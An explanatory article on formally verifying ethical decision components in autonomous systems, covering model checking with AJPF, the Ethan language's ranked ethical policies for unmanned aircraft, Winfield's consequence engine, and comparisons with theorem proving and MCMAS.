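# Formal verification of ethical decision components in autonomous systems

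## What an ethical decision component is and what model checking proves

Autonomous systems such as unmanned aircraft, driverless cars and care robots choose some of their actions without a person in control, and some of those choices raise ethical questions. One way to handle them is to give the system an ethical component, a separate part of the software that compares the available options, or vetoes some of them, on ethical grounds that its designers have written down. Since 2013 the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, with various colleagues, have built such components and applied formal verification to them, which is mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Their main tool is model checking, an automatic search through every state that a program can reach.

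The work came out of aircraft certification, in which a manufacturer presents evidence to a regulator, such as the Civil Aviation Authority in the UK, that a new type of aircraft meets the regulations. Those regulations developed over a century of manned flight and assume that a pilot is on board. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) explains that, without a pilot on board, certification must cover the hardware and software that perform each function the rules used to leave to the pilot. British guidance at the time called for unmanned aircraft to be at least as safe as manned aircraft, equivalent to them in behaviour, and transparent to other users of the airspace.

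Regulators take a pilot's ordinary decency for granted. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* that authorities assume a civilian pilot does not plan to commit murder with the aircraft, and will break the Rules of the Air, the legal code for flight, if necessary to save a life. Authorities have little choice but to assume this, because nobody can predict a person's behaviour well enough to do better. An unmanned aircraft needs the same judgement, so it cannot simply keep every rule in every emergency. Unlike a human pilot's judgement, however, a machine's can be written down in a form that a regulator can read, and engineers can then try to prove that the machine follows it.

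In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now, the philosopher James Moor calls a machine an "implicit ethical agent" if it automatically reacts ethically to given situations. An explicit ethical agent identifies the information relevant to an ethical decision and works out a judgement from it, so it acts on the basis of ethics and not merely in accordance with it.

An ethical component is explicit in this sense, but only modestly, because people fix its principles beforehand. Fixing them also makes proof possible. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) observe that designers can verify a system before anyone relies on it if they choose its ethical theory before deployment and leave it unchanged in use. A system that learns its ethics from training examples has no comparable written principles to check, and for such systems Fisher, List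 and colleagues, in *Engineering Moral Machines*, propose testing the behaviour instead.

### The agent and the layers beneath it

An autopilot can hold a path, keep the aircraft level and route it around obstacles. The pilot decides where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. *Verifiable Autonomy* (Fisher, 2015) uses this division to explain the hybrid architecture that most work in this field assumes. In that architecture, a program called a rational agent makes the pilot's decisions, and conventional control software does the autopilot's job. "Rational" means only that the program has explicit reasons for its choices, which an engineer can look up.

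*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) matches each layer of an autonomous system with its own kind of evidence. Engineers test the hardware in real surroundings, and they analyse the continuous control software mathematically and test it in simulation. They use formal verification for the agent at the top because it moves among a limited number of distinct situations, whereas the control layer has too many possible states to search, and the number may be infinite. For example, a sensor may report another aircraft 541.2 feet away, on a heading of 220.8 degrees, at 161.3 knots, but the agent may need only the belief that the separation is safe.

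Most agents in this literature are BDI agents, programs that use explicit beliefs, desires and intentions to choose plans. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, and may be incomplete or wrong. Desires, which programmers usually call goals, are what the agent should bring about, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Webster and colleagues note that these words are metaphors. A belief, for example, is a database entry such as "altitude(1000)". A plan has a trigger, a guard that states what the agent must believe for the plan to apply, and a body of steps. A plan for leaving the ramp might have the goal of completing the mission as its trigger, the belief that air traffic control has given clearance as its guard, and the command to taxi as its body. In a typical BDI language, a programmer writes all the plans.

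The ethical component works inside this agent or beside it. It receives options annotated with the ethical concerns each would violate, and compares them by these annotations. According to Charisi and colleagues, the agent relies on external entities to recognise which principles each possible action involves. Dennis and colleagues placed the comparison in the agent's own selection of plans, so the agent can still choose a bad option when every other is worse. Ronald Arkin's earlier ethical governor for military aircraft instead prohibited any plan it classified as unethical.

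### A search through three states

Suppose an unmanned aircraft is parked on the ramp and may taxi only with clearance from the tower. A simple model of it has three states.

| State | Aircraft | Clearance | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at the ramp | not given | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | at the ramp | given | 3 |
| 3 | taxiing | given | 3 |

In state 1 the tower may stay silent, which leaves the aircraft where it is, or give clearance, which moves the system to state 2. A model checker begins in state 1 and follows every transition until it finds no new state. The requirement that the aircraft never taxis without clearance takes this form in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds over time:

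□(taxiing → clearance)

The box means "always, from this moment on", and the arrow means "implies". States 1 and 2 satisfy the implication because the aircraft is not taxiing, and state 3 satisfies it because the tower has given clearance. The search ends after these three states, but it covers infinitely many possible runs because the tower may keep the aircraft waiting for any number of steps. Testing, unlike model checking, covers only the runs that somebody tries.

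A second requirement might be that the aircraft eventually taxis, written ◇taxiing, where ◇ means "now or at some later moment". This requirement fails because in one run the tower never answers and the system stays in state 1 forever. The checker returns that run as a counterexample. The engineer can then weaken the requirement to ◇clearance → ◇taxiing, which means that if clearance eventually comes, the aircraft eventually taxis. This holds in all runs of the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the tower will ever give clearance.

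Real tools reach the same result by looking for runs that violate the requirement. *Verifiable Autonomy*, a tutorial by Fisher and Dennis (not Fisher's talk of the same title), explains the method with automata, which are finite diagrams that represent sets of infinite runs. One automaton represents every possible run of the system, and another represents every run that violates the requirement. If no run belongs to both, the requirement holds. The tool explores the two automata in parallel because building the full combined diagram can take a lot of computation.

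The main limit on model checking is the amount of computation it requires. Each point at which two things could happen doubles the work that follows, so ten independent yes-or-no inputs produce 1,024 combinations at a single step. Computer scientists call this the state space explosion, and it is another reason to keep the agent small and its beliefs coarse.

Ordinary temporal logic describes facts, and an agent has only its beliefs. The field therefore adds an operator B, "the agent believes that". Webster and colleagues express the taxiing rule as

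□(B taxiing → B clearance)

so that the agent never believes it is taxiing unless it believes that it has clearance. If a fault in the radio link has produced a false belief in clearance, the aircraft breaks the rule and the formula remains true. Similar operators cover the agent's goals, its intentions and its actions.

### Checking the program instead of a model

The three-state table is a model that a person writes separately from the software. If the model includes the test for clearance but a plan's guard in the real program omits it, the proof succeeds and the aircraft may still taxi without permission. Program model checking removes this gap between model and program by searching the executions of the program itself.

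Java PathFinder, from NASA's Ames Research Center, model-checks Java programs. It runs them on a modified Java virtual machine that records every choice point, runs one branch to its end, then backtracks and runs the next. A second process checks each execution for a violation. Agent Java PathFinder, or AJPF, extends the tool to BDI languages and to properties that contain operators such as B. Most of the work on verified ethical agents uses AJPF, which is part of a larger framework called MCAPL.

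The agent's surroundings still need to be represented. Fisher, Dennis and Webster list the perceptions that could reach the agent and have the program choose among them at random. AJPF treats each random choice as a branch and explores both sides, so the result covers cases where the agent detects a survivor or misses one, and where it sees an intruder or does not. It does not show how likely each case is. Fisher and Dennis report that AJPF takes minutes or hours, while a tool that checks a separate model, such as Spin, takes seconds.

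Failed proofs can be as useful as successful ones. In one case study, an agent controlled a satellite that a leaking fuel line could push off its path. The verifiers tried to prove that the satellite would always return to its path under suitable conditions, but could not. If the agent was ordered to a new position while it was still dealing with the thruster, its goals and plans could interact so that it tried to go to two places at once. A tester could easily miss this error because it depends on when the order arrives.

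### If the assumptions hold

Every result in this field has the same form: if these assumptions hold, the component never does X. The assumptions often do more of the work than the formula suggests. The Rules of the Air require two aircraft that approach head-on each to turn right. The property that Webster and colleagues verified for this rule is

□(B intruder aircraft → ◇B emergency-avoid phase)

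or, in words, whenever the agent believes that an intruder is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has switched to its emergency avoidance phase. The formula contains no right turn. The turn comes from the route planner, which should produce a route to the right and around the other aircraft, and from the flight control system, which should fly that route. The sensor, for its part, should have detected the intruder in the first place. All of this stands in the notes beside the formula, as assumption. The same formula serves for two further rules, one on taking all possible measures against collision and one on flying dangerously close to others, and again the notes make up the difference.

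A proof can depend on assumptions without being defective, as long as they are reported with it. Assumptions can also strengthen a result by extending it from a robot's beliefs to the world. Fisher, Dennis and Webster proved that a search-and-rescue robot never believes it can leave an area unless it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. If we also assume that its sensors detect people accurately and its motors work as commanded, it follows that either the robot finds the person or nobody is there. Another approach is to include some physics in the model being checked. Webster and colleagues modelled the airspace more explicitly and verified that their aircraft always keeps at least 500 feet from an intruder. This proof assumes that the airspace model is accurate, which they propose to assess with flight simulation.

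Fisher and his colleagues do not regard the restriction to beliefs as a stopgap. They hold that one should verify what the agent tries to do, and why, and not what then happens in the world. Their example of a suitable property, with I for "the agent intends", is

B(p → ◇bad) → ¬I p

Model checking can prove that an agent never intends p if it believes p will lead to something bad. There are two reasons to verify beliefs and intentions rather than outcomes. First, nobody can model the real world exactly, so nobody can prove what an action will cause. Second, people judge one another in this way. They consider someone to have behaved safely if that person took the available information into account and competently made the safest choice, even if the result is an accident. Such a proof lets us distinguish a machine that causes harm through a mistaken belief from one that knew of the danger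 and went ahead.

Separating the correctness of an agent's choices from the accuracy of its beliefs helps accident investigators, but it does less for people on the ground, who are still at risk from an aircraft acting on mistaken beliefs. An agent that never forms any belief about danger would also satisfy the property above. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that the whole task includes checking both whether the choices are right given the beliefs and whether the beliefs are accurate, and their method addresses the first. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) accordingly claims only that its agent executes the most ethical available plan, to the best of its beliefs. The agent therefore relies on other parts of the system for good plans and accurate beliefs.

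In the early case studies, those other parts mostly did not change. Engineers could test a sensor and rely on the result afterwards, and they could expect the aircraft to run the same program that AJPF had checked. Fisher, Dennis and Webster say they did not consider planning or learning in any detail. A perception system that continues to learn can change what a belief is based on long after the proof is finished. A planner that composes its own plans can present the component with options that nobody foresaw, and a system that can rewrite its own code may remove the component. The theorem remains true in all these cases because it is conditional, but whether it still applies to the system depends on which of its assumptions fail.

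## Ranking plans by an ethical policy and proving that the agent follows it

Proving that an agent makes the most ethical choice available requires an exact definition of "more ethical". Dennis and colleagues gave one in 2013 with Ethan, a programming language for agents that control unmanned aircraft. An Ethan program contains an ethical policy, which is a finite set of ethical concerns ranked by how bad they are to violate. When every available plan does some harm, the agent compares the concerns that each plan would violate and picks the least bad plan.

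### From general concerns to ranks

The designers begin with general rules, which moral philosophers call formal concerns. The 2013 paper gives four examples: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage self, and do not damage property. It treats harm to people as the worst violation and damage to property as the mildest.

A formal concern does not tell the aircraft which actions would violate it. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground and be harmless when it is in the air. The designers therefore write a substantive version of each concern for each context, naming a concrete outcome to avoid. In Ethan every phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing, is one context. An entry in the policy has the form

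E(c, φ, i)

where c is the context, φ is the outcome and i is its rank, a whole number from 1 upwards. A higher number means a worse violation, and two concerns may share a rank.

Ranks are meaningful only within their own context. Dennis and colleagues assume that the aircraft is in exactly one context at a time and that the designers know every context in advance. If two contexts overlap, the agent may be unable to compare violations. For example, if one context ranks φ₁ at 1 and φ₂ at 2, and the other ranks φ₁ at 1 and φ₃ at 2, the agent cannot tell whether violating φ₂ is worse than violating φ₃, even though both have rank 2. For unforeseen contexts, the team suggested using a separate agent to represent the context. It would receive the aircraft's formal concerns and return the outcomes that violate them in that context. They left both problems to future work.

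### The order over plans

Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of concerns that plans p₁ and p₂ would violate. Plan p₁ is more ethical than p₂ if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. S₂ contains a concern with a higher rank than every concern in S₁.
2. At some rank i, S₁ contains fewer concerns than S₂, and at every rank above i the concerns in S₁ match those in S₂ one for one.

If neither plan is more ethical than the other, they are equally ethical. Both conditions fit into one formula. Write nₖ(p) for the number of concerns of rank k that plan p violates. Then

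p₁ ≻ p₂ if, for some rank i, nᵢ(p₁) < nᵢ(p₂), and nₖ(p₁) = nₖ(p₂) for every k > i

A reader can apply the formula by hand by writing the number of violations at each rank as a row of digits, with the worst rank on the left, and reading the row as a single number. The plan with the smallest number is best. A plan with no violations gets only zeros, so it is better than any plan with a violation.

The definition printed in 2013 differs from this one in two places. Its first condition ends with S₂ instead of S₁, so it requires a concern in S₂ that outranks every concern in S₂, including itself, which is impossible. Dennis's slides for the talk *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* support reading S₁. In them, she says that a plan is worse if the worst concern that only it violates is more serious than the worst concern that only the other plan violates.

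The printed second condition requires "exactly one" concern in S₂ for each higher-ranked concern in S₁. This wording can produce a contradiction when concerns share a rank. If p₁ violates two concerns of rank 3, and p₂ violates one of rank 3 and one of rank 1, each plan counts as more ethical than the other. Matching concerns one for one removes the contradiction and fits the team's stated aim of favouring plans that violate the fewest concerns in number and gravity.

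Dennis's slides give a different rule for ties. If two plans' worst violations are equally bad, the plan that violates more concerns in total is worse. Suppose plan A violates one concern of rank 4 and one of rank 3, while plan B violates a different concern of rank 4, one of rank 2 and one of rank 1. The row of digits is 1100 for A and 1011 for B, so B is better under the formula, but A is better under the slides' rule because it violates two concerns rather than three. The two rules agree in all three aircraft scenarios that the team published, but anyone verifying a new policy has to know which rule the program implements.

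### When the agent asks for new plans

In Ethan, the agent starts with ordinary plans that programmers wrote. Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical by default and that verifiers have already checked them against the Rules of the Air. The agent compares plans ethically only if it has no plan for its goal or the plan it tried has not worked.

Ethan extends an earlier BDI language called Gwendolen. In each cycle, a Gwendolen agent checks its sensors and messages for new beliefs, carries out the next step of an intention, and selects a plan if that step calls for one. Ethan adds a record of the plans that the agent has tried for each goal, and the agent excludes those plans when it chooses again for the same goal. When no choices remain, the agent sends an external planner its goal and a list of the concerns that apply in the current context. The planner returns new, annotated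 plans. The agent adds these to its library, tries the most ethical one first, and works through the rest if necessary.

The planner receives the concerns but not the full policy. Dennis and colleagues considered sending it the policy and asking for the single best plan, but decided against this because the aircraft would reveal its policy to the planner. Their choice also helps verification because the plans are compared inside the program that AJPF checks. The planners were stand-ins with hard-coded answers for each scenario.

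The rule against repeating a plan keeps the agent from trying the same failed manoeuvre forever. It can also lead the agent to choose worse plans, because when a mild plan fails for a temporary reason, the agent moves on to the next one even if the mild plan would now succeed.

### Brake failure and low fuel

Dennis and colleagues based their scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, runway lights stand on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed into the area on the right. The policy gives damage to the unmanned aircraft rank 1, collision with airport hardware rank 2, collision with people rank 3 and collision with a manned aircraft rank 4.

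| Route | What it risks | Ranks | Violations, rank 4 to rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft, runway lights | 1, 2 | 0011 |
| Turn right | own aircraft, person | 1, 3 | 0101 |
| Straight on | manned aircraft | 4 | 1000 |

The agent turns left. If it had only counted violations, it would have gone straight, because that route violates only one concern. The annotation for turning right leaves out the runway lights on that side. Adding them changes the row to 0111, but the agent still turns left.

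In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. The planner offers three unsafe places, and the policy has five ranks.

| Landing site | What it risks | Ranks | Violations, rank 5 to rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | critical infrastructure, objects on the ground, low-flying rule, own aircraft | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 01111 |
| Field with people | people, low-flying rule | 5, 2 | 10010 |
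| Empty public road | critical infrastructure, low-flying rule | 4, 2 | 01010 |

The agent lands on the road. The power-line landing violates everything that the road landing violates, so the road is preferred to the power line under any ranking. The ranking matters only in the comparison between the road and the field with people. Both landings break the low-flying rule, so the remaining choice is between damaging infrastructure and hitting people. An inspector who agrees that hitting people is worse therefore has to accept the outcome, unless the annotations are wrong.

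The paper's code listing for the brake failure prints the ranks in reverse, with the aircraft itself at 4, airport hardware at 3, people at 2 and the manned aircraft at 1. As printed, it gives 1100 for turning left, 1010 for turning right and 0001 for going straight on, so the agent would drive into the manned aircraft. The listing for the intruder scenario has the ranks in the correct order. The authors abridged both listings and report that the agent turned left, so this is a discrepancy in print, not evidence of a fault in the program. Still, it illustrates how easily an encoding can go wrong, because every line of the listing is well formed, no concern is missing, and a reader who takes 1 to mean "most important" would see nothing odd.

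The general policy also treats damage to property as milder than damage to the aircraft, but both scenarios above treat damage to the aircraft as the mildest violation. The agent makes the same choices under either ranking. However, Dennis and colleagues describe a context's policy as a refinement of the general one, and Ethan cannot check this because it stores only the context's policy.

### The proof for the intruder aircraft

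The published proof concerns a third emergency, in which an unmanned aircraft is cruising when another approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The agent has no ordinary plans left, so it calls the planner, which returns three options.

| Plan | What it risks | Ranks | Violations, rank 4 to rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | turn-right rule | 2 | 0010 |
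| Return to base | collision with aircraft | 4 | 1000 |
| Emergency landing | 500-foot rule, objects on the ground, collision with aircraft | 2, 3, 4 | 1110 |

In the scenario, the agent turns left, the intruder matches the turn, and the agent then returns to base, which works. For the proof, the team let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and let each plan either succeed or fail. AJPF searched all the resulting runs.

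AJPF can express what an agent believes, but at the time its property language had no terms for ethics. The team got around this by making Ethan store extra beliefs in the agent: which plans apply, which ones it has tried and which concerns each plan violates. Whenever the agent selects a plan that violates a concern φ, it also gains the belief concern(φ). Additional belief rules then let it deduce others_violate(L), which is true when every untried plan violates at least one concern in the list L. The team proved four properties:

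- □(B concern(turn-right rule) → B others_violate(turn-right rule, 500-foot rule, ground objects, aircraft))
- □(B concern(500-foot rule) → B others_violate(500-foot rule, ground objects, aircraft))
- □(B concern(ground objects) → B others_violate(ground objects, aircraft))
- □(B concern(aircraft) → B others_violate(aircraft))

The last property means that the agent picks a plan that risks hitting an aircraft only if every plan it has not yet tried carries that risk too. For each property, AJPF explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on an iMac with 4 GB of memory.

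Together, the properties establish that the worst concern violated by the chosen plan is never more serious than the worst concern violated by any untried plan. They do not cover how the agent breaks ties. For example, a faulty agent might attempt the emergency landing before it tries returning to base, although the policy prefers the return because it violates one concern and the landing violates three. All four properties would still hold, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues note that adding similar properties can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option. Here it would be enough to add that whenever the agent selects the emergency landing, it has already tried returning to base.

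If a verifier copies the lists in these formulas from the ranks in the program, a reversed ranking will pass because the lists will contain the same mistake. Writing the lists from the intended policy exposes the error. With those lists, AJPF would report a violation in the brake-failure case, because the agent with reversed ranks would go straight on towards the manned aircraft even though untried plans would avoid it.

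Dennis and colleagues call this work preliminary. They consider it undesirable to add beliefs and rules to a program only for verification, because these can affect how the program runs. If engineers deleted the additions before flight, the program that flies would differ from the one AJPF checked. A richer property language would solve this problem, but the team left that for later work. They also left open how well the method scales.

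### Varying the plans as well as the events

The 54 states cover three plans with fixed annotations. The team later checked the aircraft example in other ways, which Dennis (2023) lists in the slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics*.

One method keeps the plans and their consequences fixed but varies which plans are available. Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe such a check in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, for an aircraft that must make an emergency landing. The possible sites are a field with power lines, a field with people, an empty public road and an empty field, which gives 15 combinations with at least one site available. The team checked, among other things, that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available. This version uses the four general concerns, under which the road and the power-line field tie because both violate only the rule against damaging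 property. The more detailed policy of 2013 separates them. Dennis and Fisher use this check mainly to test whether the policy is the right one.

The broadest method uses anonymous plans instead of named ones. AJPF gives the agent plans with every possible combination of violated concerns and checks that it always selects the least unethical one. This is better evidence that the program implements the order correctly, because the result does not depend on which plans a planner offered in one scenario.

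Checking every combination can take a lot of computation. Each plan either violates each concern or does not, so m plans and n concerns give 2^(m × n) sets of annotations. Three plans and four concerns give 4,096, and five plans and six concerns give more than a billion. Treating sets that differ only in the order of the plans as the same reduces the number, but it still grows quickly. A successful search also covers only the numbers of plans that the verifier included. Extending the result to more plans takes a separate argument, such as that the program compares plans two at a time and keeps the better one.

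### What a strict ranking gives up

Ethan's agent considers whether a plan violates each ethical concern but not how badly, so a scratched wing counts the same as a destroyed aircraft. The approach is still black-and-white within each concern, although *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020), a set of verification "recipes", presents it as less black-and-white than sorting options into ethical and unethical.

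The ranking also doesn't depend on probability. Suppose that turning right carries a one-in-ten-thousand risk of hitting the member of staff, while turning left is certain to wreck the aircraft and the lights. Ethan turns left, and would do the same if the risk on the right were one in two. A single violation of a higher rank also outweighs any amount of milder harm, so under the general policy it is better to wreck any amount of property than to harm one animal.

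Someone still has to decide how to treat probabilities. Almost any flight over a town carries some risk to people. If the planner reported every such risk, most plans would violate the top concern, and the choice between them would depend on the lesser concerns. The planner needs a threshold below which it leaves a risk out of the annotation. Setting that threshold is an ethical judgement made outside the component that the team verified.

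Designers could represent degrees of severity or likelihood by splitting concerns, for instance injury into minor and fatal, or collision into likely and unlikely. Splitting each of four concerns in two raises the number of annotation sets for three plans from 4,096 to nearly 17 million. The planner would also have to estimate severity and likelihood during an emergency. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) list how far annotations should include severity and uncertainty as an unsolved problem. In her 2023 slides, Dennis still asks how reasoning about risk fits with these approaches.

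GenEth, a system by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, does take degree into account. As Dennis and Fisher describe it, GenEth scores two options on each ethical feature and compares the differences. It can therefore prefer an option that is much better for privacy and only slightly worse for patient safety. It learns which trade-offs to accept from the judgements of professional ethicists. Taking degree into account makes the rule more complicated. In one application, to a care robot with six possible actions, the rule divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions. Dennis and Fisher cite that number as a sign of how much room there is for error in writing and programming the rules.

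The Ethan policy for the brake failure is four lines long, and non-specialists can read and dispute it. A ranked list like this suits emergencies, where there are few options and probability estimates are poor. It suits routine decisions less well, because they mostly involve weighing many small risks.

### Theorem proving and deontic logic

Model checking is not the only way to prove things about ethical choices. In *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, the co-authors Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu argue for theorem proving, which derives conclusions from written premises by fixed rules of inference. They write an ethical theory in a deontic logic, a logic with operators for what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. The formula

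O(χ, a, α)

means that in context χ, agent a is obliged to perform action α. Suppose that a person has ordered the agent to do α and that the chosen ethical code makes such orders binding. An automated prover then derives the obligation from the order, and a checker confirms that each step of the proof follows a permitted rule. The agent acts on the conclusion, so each of its actions comes with a proof.

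Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's logic has operators for intention, knowledge and communication, so it can express ideas that an Ethan annotation cannot. The doctrine of double effect, for instance, sometimes permits harm as a side effect but forbids an agent to intend it. Ethan records only which concerns a plan violates, so it cannot distinguish a plan that uses harm as a means from one that causes the same harm as a side effect. Theorem proving also does not need a finite set of states. In principle, one could use it to prove that Ethan's comparison works for any number of plans, which no finite search can do.

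One disadvantage of Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's design is that the agent has to find its proof before it can act, which takes time. Dennis and Fisher point out that ethical reasoning must often happen in real time. AJPF verifies the agent before deployment, so verification doesn't slow the agent down. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives this as a benefit of building on Gwendolen.

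Principles can also conflict. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say that any two of the main ethical theories contradict each other, and they admit that their method for combining the theories is unfinished. Ethan avoids this difficulty by having people rank its concerns beforehand. All the concerns apply at once, and the ranking settles any conflict. Dennis and colleagues contrast these concerns with the contrary-to-duty imperatives studied in deontic logic, which apply only once an agent has neglected some other duty.

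Dennis argues that a system that reasons by proof still needs further checking. Its designers must describe the consequences of each action, and they can get these wrong even if every inference is valid. She concedes that model checking is limited to finite systems and can be seen as a kind of testing, but she values it because it automatically explores every path through a scenario.

The choice of logic does not determine the proof method. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Ghosh and Smith, who label a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and use model checking. It also describes work by Priya and Rao, who used a deontic temporal logic with automated theorem proving to examine loan predictions and COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Theorem proving can also be used with a ranking. *Formal verification of moral values in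 MAS* starts from an ethical rule that orders conflicting moral rules, derives formal properties from it, and uses a proof framework to show that an agent's behaviour satisfies them.

### A larger model with a different checker

AJPF has alternatives among model checkers. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) lists tools for BDI programs written in GOAL and Brahms, and explains that its method requires neither AJPF nor direct checking of the program. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) uses MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, on a model of two teams of people and drones searching a disaster area. The model's 11 agents include three drones, their human commanders, two planning agents and the environment.

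Here the engineer gives each consequence a whole number, its utility, which is negative if the consequence is harmful. Under a utilitarian principle, a drone may take an action if no other action has a higher utility. Under a do-no-harm principle, it may take any action whose utility is zero or more. In one dilemma, a drone with an almost empty battery must either crash into a football stadium or climb and hit a small passenger aircraft. If both outcomes have negative utilities, the do-no-harm principle permits neither action, whereas Ethan's order always leaves at least one plan to choose.

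In this study, utilities serve only to rank the actions, because each action has one consequence and the utilitarian principle picks the action with the highest number. It makes no difference whether harm to people scores −5 or −5,000. The model also cannot list several harms for one action, whereas Ethan does so for the left turn in the brake failure. An engineer has to combine the harms into a single outcome with a single number.

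MCMAS checked 31 formulas in 9.5 seconds on a model with about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states, compared with 54 states for AJPF. The state counts are a poor measure of the tools' relative performance because MCMAS handles large sets of states together in a compressed symbolic form, while AJPF visits states one at a time and runs a Java program to get from each to the next. AJPF also checks the agent's own program, while MCMAS checks a separate model of the teams.

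The formulas about ethical choices are also weaker than Ethan's. A typical one requires that after a drone evaluates a certain set of consequences, it moves next to the state listing the matching permitted actions. This confirms that the model moves from one step to the next as intended, whereas Ethan's properties compare the chosen plan with the alternatives. An engineer then inspects the simulations and counterexamples to judge whether the model resolves the dilemma properly, though according to the study, a stronger measure would be better.

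The study's advantage is that it covers interactions between agents, while Ethan's proofs cover only a single aircraft. Some of the study's formulas require that when one drone loses contact, the commander immediately stops the other drone in its team, which then goes into standby. Others concern when a drone may refuse a request for manual control, and what the commander knows about the drone's state at that moment. Developers of such a system could use MCMAS to check the coordination and AJPF to check the program that makes each drone's ethical choices.

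## What a proof about the component leaves out

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* describes in detail a general method for checking a decision-making component alone. The broadest check of Ethan, with anonymous plans, is one use of this method. A small stand-in program replaces the rest of the system and returns every possible combination of the inputs that could reach the component. If a property holds for every combination, it holds whatever the sensors report, and nobody has to model roads, weather or people.

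As with the taxiing rule, the properties concern the agent's beliefs. The verifier therefore checks □B¬bad instead of □¬bad and needs further assumptions to reach a conclusion about the world. Verifiers can also check several agents separately and deduce properties of the whole group from the results. The alternative is to build one detailed model of the whole system and its surroundings. Such a model also contains assumptions, but they are so deep inside it that users and even the modellers may not notice them.

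### The consequence engine

One robot has gone through both kinds of check, alone and in a small simulated world, with very different results. The roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues had given it a consequence engine, a component that simulates each action the robot could take next and passes on only the most ethical ones. In the test scenario a person walks towards a hole. The robot normally avoids collisions, but it may bump into the person if that prevents a fall. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine so that AJPF could check it. The new version works in four steps:

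1. Simulate every available action and record the outcomes for each type of actor, for example that a human falls into the hole.
2. Look up the severity of each outcome. Winfield's design suggested 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall.
3. Take the type of actor whose safety comes first, add up its severities under each action, and keep only the actions with the lowest total.
4. Repeat step 3 for the next type of actor, using only the actions that remain.

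If s(h, a) is the total severity for actors of type h under action a, step 3 turns a set of actions A into

keep(h, A) = {a ∈ A : s(h, a) ≤ s(h, b) for every b ∈ A}

When humans take priority over the robot, the engine returns keep(robot, keep(human, A)). Suppose one action lets a person fall (10 for the human, 0 for the robot), another causes a collision (4 for each), and a third causes a collision and also drops the robot into the hole (4 for the human, 10 or more for the robot). The filter for humans removes the first action, and the filter for the robot removes the third, so the engine selects the second.

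Adding up severities can let several mild violations outweigh a graver one, which Ethan's order never allows. With these scores, one fall counts for more than two collisions (8) but less than three (12). The engine would therefore let one person fall into the hole if the only alternative were to collide with three people.

For the isolated check, Dennis and colleagues gave the engine four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄. The stand-in environment could attach any of four outcomes to each one: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. Each outcome is either present or absent, so one action has 2⁴ = 16 possible annotations and four actions have 16⁴ = 65,536. AJPF explored all of them, and the team concluded that the engine always selected the least bad action. One of the properties they proved is

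□(B selected(a₁) ∧ B outcome(a₁, human in hole) → B outcome(a₂, human in hole) ∧ B outcome(a₃, human in hole) ∧ B outcome(a₄, human in hole))

The engine selects an action that puts the human in the hole only if every other action does too. Another property is that the engine selects an action that drops the robot into the hole only if each alternative also does so, puts the human in the hole, or involves the human in a collision.

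A faulty engine can still satisfy these properties. Suppose that every action causes a collision with the human and that one action also drops the robot into the hole. An engine that selected this action would satisfy both properties, because the alternatives also harm the human. Verifying the complete order requires further formulas, as with ties in Ethan. The check also assigned each outcome to an action at most once. With three people present, the engine could choose one fall over three collisions, which would make the first property false.

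### The same engine in a small world

Dennis and colleagues also ran the engine in a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF verified that the robot always reaches its goal, but it could not verify that the humans never fall into the hole. The team exported the model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculated that human 1 never falls and human 2 falls with probability 0.71875.

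The cause is the robot's first move. At the start neither human is next to the hole, so the engine predicts no harm from any safe move and passes them all to a separate rule. That rule picks the move that ends closest to the goal, which always takes the robot to the same far corner. If human 2 then steps up to the edge, the hole lies between the robot and human 2, and the robot cannot reach human 2 in a straight line without falling in.

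This result is consistent with the isolated proof. At that point human 2 falls whichever action the engine selects, so it selects the least bad one, as the isolated check established it would. The probability depends on a rule outside the engine for choosing among moves that the engine ranks equally. Dennis and colleagues note that a random choice among suitable squares would have changed the outcome.

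They could prove a conditional property for the grid:

□(B danger(human 1) ∧ B path to(human 1) → □¬B human 1 in hole)

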